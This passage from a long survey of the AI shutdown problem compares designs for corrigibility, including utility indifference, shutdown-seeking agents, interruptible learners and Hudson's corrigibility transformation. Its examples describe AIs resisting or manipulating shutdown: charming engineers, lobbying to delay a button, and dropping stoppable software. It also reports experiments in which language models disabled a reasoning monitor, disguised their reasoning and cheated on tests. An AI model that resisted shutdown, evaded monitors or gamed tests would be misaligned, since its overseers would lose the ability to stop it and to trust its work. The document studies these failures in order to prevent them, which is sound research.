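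To compare these choices, suppose a runaway reaction would cause a loss of 1,000. The chance of one is 20 percent if the AI halts instantly, 2 percent if it keeps control for ten minutes, and 0.1 percent if it keeps control for thirty or more. Suppose also that each extra minute of control adds an expected loss of 0.1, because the AI might make errors or misuse its access. If the operators pressed the switch because they suspect sabotage, the expected loss is 5 per minute instead.

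| Time the AI has after the press | Expected loss from a runaway reaction | Total expected loss, ordinary press | Total expected loss, suspected sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instant halt) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 21 | 70 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 4 | 151 |
| 3 days (full reversal) | 1 | 433 | 21,601 |

The best time limit for shutting down is thirty minutes after an ordinary press, or ten minutes if the operators suspect sabotage. The operators should set these limits beforehand, because an AI that could choose its own limit could pick a long one to keep running.

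Some tests of current agents would count any wind-down as a failure. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers ask an agent to check a server's disk space, memory and running processes, and after its first or second command they tell it to halt. The agent counts as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. That is reasonable for this task, because an agent that is only reading a server's statistics has nothing to make safe before it stops. But an agent that used one more command to close a valve would also count as having failed to stop. A test for an agent that controls machinery would need to specify which actions it may take after the halt.

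### Surroundings that can take over

The instant halt performed badly because the reactor depended on the AI for cooling. Suppose the plant has a separate controller that takes over as soon as the AI stops, which cuts the chance of a runaway reaction after an instant halt to 0.1 percent. The expected loss is then 1, whatever the operators' reason for pressing the switch, and an instant halt beats every wind-down in the table.

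Many plants already have protection of this kind. Perez describes automatic systems that close valves when a measurement crosses a threshold, often designed so that losing power or signal moves the plant toward a safe state. The AI must not be able to rewrite these systems. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

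The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. For the resin plant, it might mean a cool reactor, closed valves, no pending orders and a working controller. Preparing the plant this way would also help satisfy Carey and Everitt's caution condition, because stopping the AI would then do less harm.

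### Plans that operators can abort

The AI can also make stopping safer by allowing for a possible press when it chooses its plans. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI that paints a car pink by building tiny machines that copy themselves. Pressing an ordinary shutdown switch suspends the AI, but the machines may keep copying themselves. An AI with an *abort* button would have designed the machines to all destroy themselves on a single instruction. At every stage of the plan, the combined effect of the work already done and the abort should be small.

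At the resin plant, an abortable plan might use small batches that cool quickly and orders that the plant can cancel. These choices have drawbacks, and an AI that cares only about making resin won't accept them unless it also expects to gain from being ready to stop. Soares and colleagues' theorem implies that an AI that is indifferent to whether the switch is pressed wouldn't accept them either.

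Some work has stages that are hard to abort without doing damage. For instance, removing concrete once it is in the ground may do more damage than leaving it. The AI could tell the engineers before it begins such a stage, so that they can decide whether to proceed while stopping is still easy. Arbital describes a safe abort as harder to specify than a simple shutdown and recommends working on shutdown first.

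### Limiting further impact

Instead of listing everything the AI may do while winding down, a designer could ask it to change as little as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a general definition of low impact that would prevent a powerful AI from changing the world extensively. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a penalty proportional to

E[ distance between (outcome | π₀) and (outcome | π) ],

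where π is the policy the AI is considering and π₀ is a policy of doing nothing. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" is simpler to define or teach than a complete list of bad effects.

After a press, the AI's measured impact depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means taking no action from that moment on, an instant halt has no impact by definition, even if the reactor explodes, while cooling the reactor counts as interference. If it means never having started work, the penalty on impact favors undoing all of the AI's work. A better baseline might be what a competent crew would do if it took over at the moment of the press. Cooling the reactor would then have little impact, because the crew would cool it too. But the AI would have to predict the crew's actions, and someone would have to decide what counts as competent.

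Arbital makes a similar point about a nuclear power plant. People would want an AI that shuts one down to err on the side of preventing a radioactive release, rather than aim for typical consequences. That preference is hard to build into a measure of impact without also telling the AI which effects are bad.

A badly chosen measure can also encourage new interference. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged, and another that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. After the switch is pressed at the resin plant, an AI with a similar goal might buy resin elsewhere so that customers don't notice the stoppage.

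Armstrong noticed a further problem that arises when two AIs can do the same job. Each may conclude that its own work has almost no impact, because the other would do it anyway. If two purchasing agents could each place the midnight orders, neither would expect canceling its own orders to reduce the impact. The designer would need to measure the effect of stopping both.

Even an imperfect measure could help the operators choose. Arbital suggests using one to rank a plan's largest effects and ask the operators about them. The AI could list these effects, and the likely consequences of stopping at each stage, before anyone presses the switch, so that nobody has to wait for the list in an emergency.

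### Which programs have to stop

Shutdown has to stop everything that is still carrying out the AI's plans, including sub-agents, scheduled tasks and programs on other people's computers. The shutdown signal should go directly to each sub-agent. If only the main AI received it, one faulty program could leave all the others running. The main AI might also withhold the signal, since experiments have found models that break their instructions to protect other AIs.

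*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a way to stop the work that AI agents have started or delegated in test environments. The environment records all of this work, and the agents can't change the records. After a stop, a controller uses the records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The sequence matters because stopping one program may start another. For example, if a backup program begins placing orders whenever the purchasing agent stops responding, the controller has to disable the backup first.

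Some services have to continue after the agent stops. Lu proposes that a trusted replacement take them over first, as the ordinary control system does with the reactor's cooling. The operators should choose the replacement, since an AI that chose it could keep one of its own sub-agents running by labelling it safety equipment.

A separate program then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In an emergency, Lu recommends stopping first and checking afterward. The method depends on complete records. If some are missing, the operators may have to stop unrelated work too. An AI deployed across several companies would probably be harder to track than one in a test environment.

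*Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines whether the software that runs AI agents enforces its own controls. Operators assume that pausing an agent or canceling its work stops it from affecting the outside world. The paper proposes a gate outside the agent that every action with an outside effect must pass through. If a parallel task submits an action during a pause, the gate holds it, and the action never takes effect if the human rejects it. At the resin plant, such a gate could hold the midnight orders even if the purchasing agent failed to cancel them.

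A gate cannot recall an email that has arrived or a payment that has gone through. Perez gives a larger example, in which an AI diverts electricity to its own computers, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the AI is stopped and take days to recover, so someone has to arrange beforehand for another source of water during that time.

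Restarting the AI also needs care, because its saved state may contain whatever caused the problem. Lu would require a checked configuration and a review of any saved instructions or memory before work resumes. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none fully explains what to preserve after a stop or when the system may restart.

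## Can the AI's goals be balanced so that it is indifferent to the press?

Even if the suspend goal, U_S, is a good one, an AI that switches to it from the normal goal, U_N, has a motive to influence the press if it expects more utility under one goal than under the other. A designer could try to remove that motive by making the two expected utilities equal.

Suppose normal work at the building site is worth 10 to the AI, and the engineers will press the switch with probability 0.5. The AI could give up 1 unit of normal work to charm the engineers, reducing the probability to 0.1, or to irritate them, raising it to 0.9. The table gives the AI's expected utility for each choice, with the best in bold.

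| Value of work | Value of shutdown | Leave the engineers alone | Charm them | Irritate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | **27.1** | 11.9 |

If shutdown is worth 0, the AI expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from leaving the engineers alone and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from charming them, so it charms them to prevent the press. If shutdown is worth 20, it causes the press. If shutdown is worth 10, it has no reason to do either. But if a new contract then raises the value of the work to 30, the AI goes back to charming the engineers.

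Soares and colleagues prove in general that, for any act that makes a press less likely but reduces the AI's success at its normal goal, the AI prefers that act to its default if shutdown is worth little enough. They prove the same about acts that make a press more likely when shutdown is worth too much. In the example, the AI leaves the engineers alone if the value of shutdown is between 7.75 and 10.25. That range exists only because charming and irritating people reduce the AI's success at its normal goal. If each reduced it by 0.01 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.9775 and 10.0025. A more capable AI would probably find ways to influence people with a smaller loss, so its designer would need a more exact balance.

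Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the problem with a perfectly informed AI that runs a car factory. The AI gets 2 points for each petrol car it builds until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1 point. In each time step the AI can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth step. The AI lobbied for delay at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. When a single round of lobbying could delay the press by at least a step and a half, the public never pressed the button during the simulation's 25 steps.

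Holtman then changed the value of an electric car made after the press. The lobbying stopped when the value was exactly 2, because each car was worth the same before and after the press. At 1.5 the AI lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Someone has to choose this value before the factory opens, because if people choose it when they press the button, the AI can lobby them about it too.

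### An AI that wants to be shut down

If designers can't balance the goals exactly, they might prefer to err toward shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. The operators make shutdown hard to reach and offer it in exchange for useful work. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by codes. An AI that can't hack the safe has to earn access by doing its tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

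Conitzer develops the idea with two sandboxes, one inside the other. A sandbox is a computing environment that cuts a program off from everything outside it. The AI starts in the inner sandbox, which is deliberately weak, and its shutdown button is just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. Every ability that would worry the operators should offer a way out of the inner sandbox. If they fear the AI getting free access to the web, they can set up a page that shuts it down on the first visit. If they fear manipulation, they can set puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating anyone. The AI has a secondary goal of being helpful, which it pursues if it can't reach the button.

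One objection is that such an AI may do harm to get itself shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the operators can make misbehavior a poor way to get shut down. Suppose the AI values shutdown at 20. Honest work leads to shutdown with probability 0.9 and wrecking a crane with probability 0.99, so the AI expects 18 from work and 19.8 from sabotage. The operators could respond to sabotage with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it is barely running and can't influence anyone. If the AI values a slow shutdown at only 5, it expects 4.95 from sabotage and does the work.

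This reply assumes that the engineers can tell sabotage from an accident and cut the computing power before the damage is done. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that failures would be safe, because the operators can adjust the AI's surroundings and try again. In their example, an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off. The operators can easily try again after a disturbing picture, but less easily after something more harmful. Their third suggestion is to use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test a development process and then deploy AIs with other goals. That avoids the problem of AIs manipulating users, but the deployed AIs lack the tripwire.

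Conitzer is more cautious and sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI with abilities between the two before they build the dangerous one.
- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
- People will then stop building stronger AIs.

The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because a company whose AI keeps turning itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer also worries that an AI could fail to escape for years, until people depend on it, and then succeed.

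A shutdown-seeking AI lacks two of the three properties by design. It stops even when nobody has decided it should, and it has a strong motive to bring about a press. Orderly suspension is also doubtful. Goldstein and Robinson say that an AI seeking *temporary* shutdown might first set up defenses against being permanently disabled while it was off. They expect less of this from an AI that seeks permanent shutdown, but that AI would have a motive to prevent a restart. It may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. The proposal makes more sense as a failsafe for an AI that nobody can otherwise control, which is how Conitzer presents it. In its favor, rewarding an AI in training for pressing a button is much simpler than giving it the exact balance that indifference requires.

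### How the correction term works

*Utility indifference* is meant to keep the balance exact by having the AI recompute it. The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person, unless it didn't care about the explosion. Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* describes the method as compensation. An AI that expects to lose by a change in its goals will accept the change if the designer compensates it with extra utility.

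Soares and colleagues write the payment as a correction term, f. Let v_N(a) be the expected value of an act a by the normal goal if there is no press, and let v_S(a) be its expected value by the suspend goal if there is one. The AI's utility is then

U = U_N if there is no press; U = U_S + f(a) if there is,

with f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a). The first part of f repays the AI for the normal work it loses. The second part takes away whatever it would gain from the suspend goal. The AI's expected utility follows in three steps:

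1. If there is no press, the AI expects v_N(a).
2. If there is a press, it expects v_S(a) + v_N(a) − v_S(a), which is also v_N(a).
3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives P(no press) · v_N(a) + P(press) · v_N(a). The probabilities add up to 1, so the total is v_N(a).

The probability of a press no longer affects the AI's choice. Even if it knows that the engineers are about to press the switch, it chooses as if it were sure they won't. In the earlier example, it expects 10 from leaving them alone and 9 from either charming or irritating them. After the new contract, the figures are 30 and 29, so the good news no longer gives it a reason to influence them.

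The AI still suspends itself after a press because only U_S affects its final act. By then it has already chosen a, so f(a) is fixed, and adding the same number to every option's value doesn't change which option is best.

### Why it won't pay to keep a crane stoppable

Suppose the AI is about to write the software for its cranes. Careful software brings each crane to a safe halt after a press, but takes a little longer to write, which lowers the value of the normal work from 10 to 9.99. Quick software ignores the switch. If the engineers press it, a crane keeps swinging and may kill someone, which has a value of −1,000 under the suspend goal.

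| | Careful software | Quick software |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the normal goal, v_N | 9.99 | 10 |
| Value by the suspend goal, v_S | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction, f = v_N − v_S | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| What the AI expects after a press, v_S + f | 9.99 | 10 |

The AI writes the quick software, and it would do the same if the suspend goal scored the accident at minus a billion. The correction compensates it for any loss under the suspend goal, including losses it causes itself. Soares and colleagues prove that no difference under the suspend goal can outweigh even the smallest difference under the normal goal. For the same reason, the AI would remove the shutdown function from its own code if that saved a moment of computing.

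According to Arbital, Armstrong's first version has a similar flaw because the correction includes the suspend goal with a minus sign, so anything that makes matters worse after a press also makes the correction larger. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's 2015 version avoids this failure, but its AI acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) extended the 2010 idea to agents whose utility functions can change in more general ways.

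Soares and colleagues see little hope of fixing this problem with the correction term, because the compensation that causes it also makes the AI indifferent. They trace the failure to a conflict between two of their five requirements: the AI should keep its sub-agents stoppable, and it should otherwise act like an agent with only the normal goal, U_N. But such an agent would write the quick software.

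### The coin toss

The second failure is that the correction does not ensure non-influence. Suppose the AI is waiting for a fair coin toss that is worth 10 by its normal goal if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed switch would then mean that the coin had landed heads, so v_N would be 10. The correction makes a press worth the same as no press, so the AI would expect 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and it builds the arm.

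The coin still lands tails half the time. The arm only changes which outcomes occur when the switch is unpressed, and those are the only outcomes the AI counts. The AI would sacrifice up to 5 units to build the arm. Building it raises v_N, so this is consistent with the proof that the AI never accepts a lower v_N to change the chance of a press.

At the building site, the AI might choose between a standard foundation worth 100 and an experimental one that is worth 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The experimental one has an expected value of 10. But if the AI can arrange to be shut down whenever the experiment fails, it values the experimental foundation at the full 1,000 and chooses it. An AI that can't reach its own switch could resolve to do damage after every disappointment, so that the engineers press the switch. If the engineers instead tend to press the switch after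 something the AI considers very good news, the AI has a motive to change the engineers.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that the AI might avoid this mistake by reasoning about what its acts cause.

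### Fixed weights and causal reasoning

Another approach is to give up the correction term and weight the two goals in a fixed proportion, whatever the real chance of a press. Arbital considers an agent that maximizes

0.75 · E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25 · E[U_S | a, press].

This solves the crane problem. Careful software scores about 7.5, while quick software scores 7.5 − 250 = −242.5, so the AI chooses careful software and accepts a small loss to keep the crane stoppable.

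The AI can still manage the news, however, by arranging for the switch to be pressed if something bad happens. For example, it can buy a lottery ticket and resolve to press the switch if the ticket loses. The switch then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, and the AI gives that outcome a weight of 75 percent, however unlikely a win is. If the prize is worth 1,000 and the real chance of winning is one in a million, the ticket is worth 0.001, but the AI values it at 750. The AI could also resolve to press the switch if an approaching asteroid hits Earth, and then treat a 99 percent chance of impact as 25 percent.

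Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for an act that remains best when the weights equal the real probabilities that follow from it. Arbital shows why a simple version of this search may never settle. Suppose the asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting, and the AI starts by giving a press a weight of 10 percent. Pressing the switch only if the asteroid hits seems to lower the chance of impact to 10 percent. But that plan makes the real chance of a press 99 percent, and with that weight the opposite plan looks better. The opposite plan makes a press unlikely again, so the AI returns to the first plan and the cycle repeats.

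Their actual proposal uses causal reasoning. It selects an act a₀ that maximizes

P(no press | a₀) · E[U_N | a, do(no press)] + P(press | a₀) · E[U_S | a, do(press)]

over all acts a, where do() has the same meaning as in the definition of obedience. In each half of the sum, the AI imagines the switch in a given position regardless of what any arm or resolution would have done to it. The lottery ticket therefore wins one time in a million in both halves, and connecting it to the switch achieves nothing. The AI also gives the suspend goal some weight whenever a press is possible, so it has a reason to write the careful crane software.

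Balancing the goals this way makes the AI plan with an inaccurate picture of the world. Suppose the engineers always press the switch when the gas alarm sounds. In the "no press" half of the sum, the AI has to consider an alarm that sounds while the switch stays unpressed, although it knows that this almost never happens. It might devote a lot of resources to continuing to work through gas leaks. Arbital suggests that such an agent could misbehave because it gives the actual world a very low probability, or even zero.

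### Armstrong's later methods

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, describes another way to keep the AI's influence out of the comparison, called a *policy counterfactual*. The AI's reward depends on whether the press would have happened if the AI had always followed some default policy. The AI can't change what would have happened under that policy, so it gains nothing by building an arm or charming the engineers.

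This approach weakens the AI's incentive to have the switch follow its operators' decisions. Suppose the default policy is to stand idle. The engineers would have stopped even an idle AI for an approaching storm, so the AI accepts that press. But an idle AI would not have poured a bad foundation, so the engineers would have had no such reason to stop it. If the real AI pours one and they press the switch, its reward still favors carrying on. A default of building to the standard plan would cover more presses, but the AI would still ignore any that resulted from departing from the plan, which may be the ones that matter most.

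Armstrong's post *Indifference utility functions* compensates the AI differently. It supposes that a press occasionally fails to change the AI's goal. When the change goes through, the AI receives

C = E[U_N | press, change fails] − E[U_S | press, change goes through].

This removes the AI's motive for building the arm. If it builds the arm and the coin lands heads, the switch stays unpressed and the outcome is worth 10. If the coin lands tails, the switch is pressed and the AI is compensated with the value it would have expected under its normal goal if the press had failed, which after tails is 0. The AI therefore expects 5, the same as if it had only watched.

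The formula doesn't fix the crane problem. The suspend goal still has a minus sign, so the AI still gets full compensation for a crane that won't stop. The AI also plans as if every press would fail, so it may begin a pour that it can't finish before the engineers stop it. The failures must also be random, because an AI that could decide which presses failed would manage the news again by making them fail only after heads.

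### Learners that ignore interruptions

*Indifference and compensatory rewards*, also by Armstrong, treats all these methods as ways of giving the AI a compensatory reward. The right amount is the value the AI expects from its old reward and policy minus the value it expects from the new ones. For some learning systems that difference is zero, so they need no compensatory reward.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied whether a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards how much each action is worth, would learn to avoid interruptions. For example, a delivery robot might pass the engineers' hut on its usual route. Its best next move from the hut leads to a reward of 10, but half the time the engineers interrupt it there and it gets nothing. A detour that avoids the hut is worth 8.

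Two standard learning methods treat this differently. Q-learning values a place by the best move available from it, so the hut remains worth 10 and the robot keeps using that route. Sarsa values a place by the moves the agent actually makes, including forced ones, so the hut's value falls to 5 and the robot learns to take the detour. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) reports that some agents, such as Q-learners, are already safely interruptible, and others, such as Sarsa, need only a simple change. With this change, Sarsa updates its estimates after an interruption as if it had made its best move.

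Arbital points out that these agents are interruptible because they can't understand that they might be interrupted. A Q-learner assumes that it will always make the best move, so it can't expect an interruption, however many it has had. An AI that understood how a shutdown would affect its work could anticipate one before the first press. The proofs also don't cover agents that can rewrite themselves. And an interruption only forces the agent to do nothing for a while, which is fine for a delivery robot but would leave a crane's beam hanging in the air.

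Holtman proposes a safety layer for more capable agents that works on any agent with a utility function. Like Armstrong's correction, it has the agent compute the balance at the moment of the press. Unlike the 2015 version, according to Holtman, it gives the agent a motive to protect the important parts of the layer. Holtman claims that the layer meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, and the model behind the proofs includes sub-agents the AI might build. The proofs cover a large class of "non-hostile" worlds, which contain no force strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman acknowledges that later work found an agent that satisfies every requirement and is still less corrigible than its makers would like.

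### Scoring the AI as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* first gives the AI a reliable way to refuse shutdown requests without setting back its goal. The AI then has no reason to sacrifice progress toward that goal to avoid shutdown in some other way. Finally, Hudson changes the goal so that the AI doesn't refuse.

In the grid described earlier, the agent can go straight to its target or first detour to a button that disables shutdown requests. Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the detour subtracts 1 point, and an agent that takes the direct route receives a shutdown request 90 percent of the time. The transformation scores every action as if the agent were going to refuse the request, then adds a small bonus, here 0.5, if the agent accepts it.

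| Route and response to a request | Value by the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept | 1 | **10.5** |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

After the transformation, the agent takes the direct route and accepts any request. It receives its score when it chooses an action and gives no weight to later scores, so it has no reason to protect its future. It can plan because the scores are predictions of long-run value under the original goal.

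Hudson proves that the transformed goal meets *Corrigibility Transformation*'s definition of a corrigible goal and performs as well as the original until the first request arrives. No other corrigible goal does better. In the coin toss example, the AI also gains nothing by building an arm that presses the switch on tails. A refused press changes nothing, so the expected value stays at 5, minus the cost of the arm.

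The crane problem returns, however. If the AI scores its acts as if it will refuse every request, writing careful software lowers the score by 0.01 and achieves nothing. Hudson's extension also lets the AI refuse requests on behalf of its sub-agents, and adds a penalty for creating sub-agents that aren't corrigible. The penalty exceeds the difference in value between the best and worst actions, so the AI never takes an action that incurs it. But the designer has to list those actions. Hudson suggests that for now the list could cover training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible, which would leave out crane software written in the ordinary way.

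Letting the AI refuse without penalty is itself a risk. If training gave the AI the original goal but not the bonus for accepting, the operators would have built an AI that wants to refuse and given it a way to do so.

The table compares the main designs on the three properties.

| Design | Tracking: does it accept a press? | Non-influence | Orderly suspension: does it keep its machinery stoppable? |
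|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mixture with a fixed balance | Yes | Only until its prospects change | Yes, if a press seems likely enough |
| Shutdown-seeking | Yes, but it also stops without one | No | Doubtful |
| Correction term f | Yes | No, it manages the news | No |
| Fixed weights | Yes | No, it manages the news | Yes |
| Olah and Taylor's causal version | Yes | Yes in the coin toss | Yes, but it may plan for the wrong situations |
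| Policy counterfactual | Only if the press would have come under the default policy | Yes | Only for those presses |
| Compensation based on failed presses | Yes | Yes, if the failures are random | No |
| Interruptible learners | Yes, because the interruption is forced | Yes, if they can't foresee a press | No |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | Yes, if interfering always costs something | Only for actions on the designer's list |

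None of these designs gives the AI a reason to make sure the switch reflects the operators' decision. They concern what it does about a press, and most would let it leave a jammed switch unrepaired.

### Testing the transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* reports three experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned to cross the grid, with 64 training runs for each design. In the two versions of the grid where the request tile was active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of runs, about as often as a request arrived. Ordinary agents refused in 78 and 86 percent of runs. Agents that had no way to refuse pressed the disabling button in 63 and 80 percent, as the theory predicts. When there were no requests, the transformed agents always reached the target.

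The comparison with rewards for shutdown is less convincing. One group of agents received 128 points for accepting a shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, yet they accepted in only 9 percent of runs, so they hadn't learned their own goal properly. All the agents had begun with 512 practice episodes in which they refused shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes may not have been enough for this group to learn to accept it.

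In the second experiment, the agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents rejected about 95 percent of these updates, while transformed agents accepted 98 percent. Agents with a large reward for updates accepted nearly as many, but they often passed over ripe fruit beside them to look for an update, so they were trying to bring about their own correction.

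The third experiment tested the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. Another model monitored their reasoning and shut them down before they produced any code if it detected that they meant to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time when their instructions mentioned that they could, and 1 percent of the time when the instructions gave them the transformed goal instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to almost none. They still tried to cheat in 92 percent of cases, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged.

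These models received the goal in a prompt, so the result shows only that they can follow a description of it, not that they would keep to it when other instructions or habits from training conflict with it. None of the three prompts simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, an instruction that might have worked equally well. Hudson expects a model to learn the goal more robustly if developers use it in training, but leaves testing this to further experiments.

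## Can the AI have no preference either way about when it is shut down?

Indifference to the switch is fragile because it requires two values to be exactly equal, and at the building site a new contract was enough to make them unequal. A designer might instead want an AI that still has no preference between running and stopping after the new contract.

People often lack preferences in this way. Someone may be unable to choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and may stay undecided even if the seaside hotel improves its offer by adding free breakfast. They have a *preferential gap* between the holidays, which means that they prefer neither and that a slight improvement to one, known as a sweetening, may not change that. They would be indifferent between two identical rooms in the same hotel, because any sweetening, such as free breakfast with one room, would settle the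 choice.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines preferences by how an agent behaves. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Preferences without gaps are *complete*. An agent that ranks outcomes by a single utility function always has complete preferences, because any two utilities are either equal or unequal.

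### Why one complete ranking won't do

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that the behavior designers want already implies a gap. Consider three ways the week could end on the building site:

- A₁: nobody presses the switch, and the foundation has a shallow crack.
- A₂: nobody presses the switch, and the foundation is sound.
- B: the engineers press the switch, and the AI suspends itself.

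The AI should use resources to turn A₁ into A₂, since otherwise it is no use as a builder. It should not use any to move between A₁ and B, or between A₂ and B, in either direction. If its ranking is complete, this means it ranks both A₁ and A₂ equal to B. But then it also ranks A₁ equal to A₂, and has no reason to prevent the crack.

An AI with a utility function could also leave the switch alone because moving it loses more utility than it gains, but this doesn't help much. If moving the switch lowers its utility by ε, the AI refuses to move it in either direction only if B's value is within ε of the value of every outcome without a press. Any two of those outcomes can then differ in value by at most 2ε. For example, if charming the engineers lowers its utility by 0.01, the AI can value a sound foundation at most 0.02 above a cracked one. Armstrong's correction term avoids the contradiction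 by giving B a different value depending on what the AI did beforehand.

The argument assumes that preferences are transitive, so an AI that ranks A equal to B and B equal to C must also rank A equal to C. Wentworth mentions that a designer could give up transitivity instead, but doesn't pursue it. He also uses "no preference" differently from Thornley. He means that the AI won't give up either outcome to get the other, whereas Thornley means that it chooses between them at random, which would be a bad way to decide whether to obey the shutdown switch.

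### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's earlier paper *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence their switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the model behind the first. The AI can leave the switch alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also lower that probability to f or raise it to h. The theorem assumes six things about the AI:

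- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Moving probability between two results makes no difference to it if it is indifferent between them.
- It plans by predicting what it will do at the next step and choosing now with that in mind.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it tried to influence the switch.

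If such an AI prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably acts to prevent the press. If its preference is the other way round, it reliably acts to cause the press. The proof is short:

1. The AI predicts what it will get if it keeps running, R, and what it will get if it stops, S.
2. It doesn't care about the attempt itself, so R and S are as good after an attempt to influence the switch as they are without one.
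3. Its three acts therefore differ only in the chance of S. With f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, prevention gives a 90 percent chance of R, leaving the switch alone gives 50 percent, and causing a press gives 10 percent.
4. If the AI prefers R, it prefers the act with the highest chance of R, which is prevention. If it prefers S, it causes the press.

Even a tiny preference for R is enough, because the theorem assumes that the AI gives up nothing by influencing the switch. An AI could avoid the result by having no preference between R and S, but the second theorem shows how rarely that is possible with complete preferences. Suppose the AI prefers to earn more money, and compare a shutdown on Friday with running until Monday and earning $1, $2, $3 or $4. If the AI lacks a preference between the shutdown and earning $2, completeness means that it is indifferent between them, so any improvement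 to one option would make the AI prefer that option. It therefore prefers earning $3 or $4 to the shutdown, and the shutdown to earning $1. It can lack a preference in at most one of the four comparisons, or in at most one of a hundred if there are a hundred possible amounts.

By the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about the future, the more it will give up to influence the switch. Suppose an AI can give up 1 unit of work today to avoid a certain shutdown tonight, and would then do 1 unit of work every day afterwards. If it values each day at 40 percent of the day before, the future work is worth 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 0.67 units, so it accepts the shutdown. If it values each day at 90 percent of the day before, the future work is worth 9 units, so it gives up today's work to avoid the shutdown. This is a problem for designers who want an AI to complete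 long projects, because such an AI needs to be patient.

### Preferring to stop once asked

Thorstad thinks the first theorem leaves out the ordinary case in which an instruction changes what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he prefers to drop it. The theorem describes only the dog's preference before the command.

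Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may ask the AI to shut down. He treats a request as evidence of danger, so the AI may come to prefer shutting down. An AI that respects human wishes also no longer meets the sixth condition, because it cares that blocking the switch after a request defies the people who made it, even if everything afterwards turns out the same.

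This works well for tracking but not for non-influence. Suppose the AI values running without a request at 10, stopping after a request at 6, and continuing in defiance of a request at 2. It will obey every request. But if the engineers will ask it to stop with probability 0.5, its expected value is 8. If it can charm them into never asking, at a loss of 1, its expected value is 9, so it prefers to charm them.

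To remove that motive, the AI would need to respect people enough to leave their decision alone before they have made it. Thorstad could reply that an AI with ordinary concern for people would have such respect. His argument is stronger when applied to catastrophe, his main subject, because an AI that often fails to do what people want may still care enough not to destroy them after an emphatic warning. But that much concern is not enough for a designer who wants the engineers to decide freely on an ordinary working day.

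### Preferences only between equal lengths

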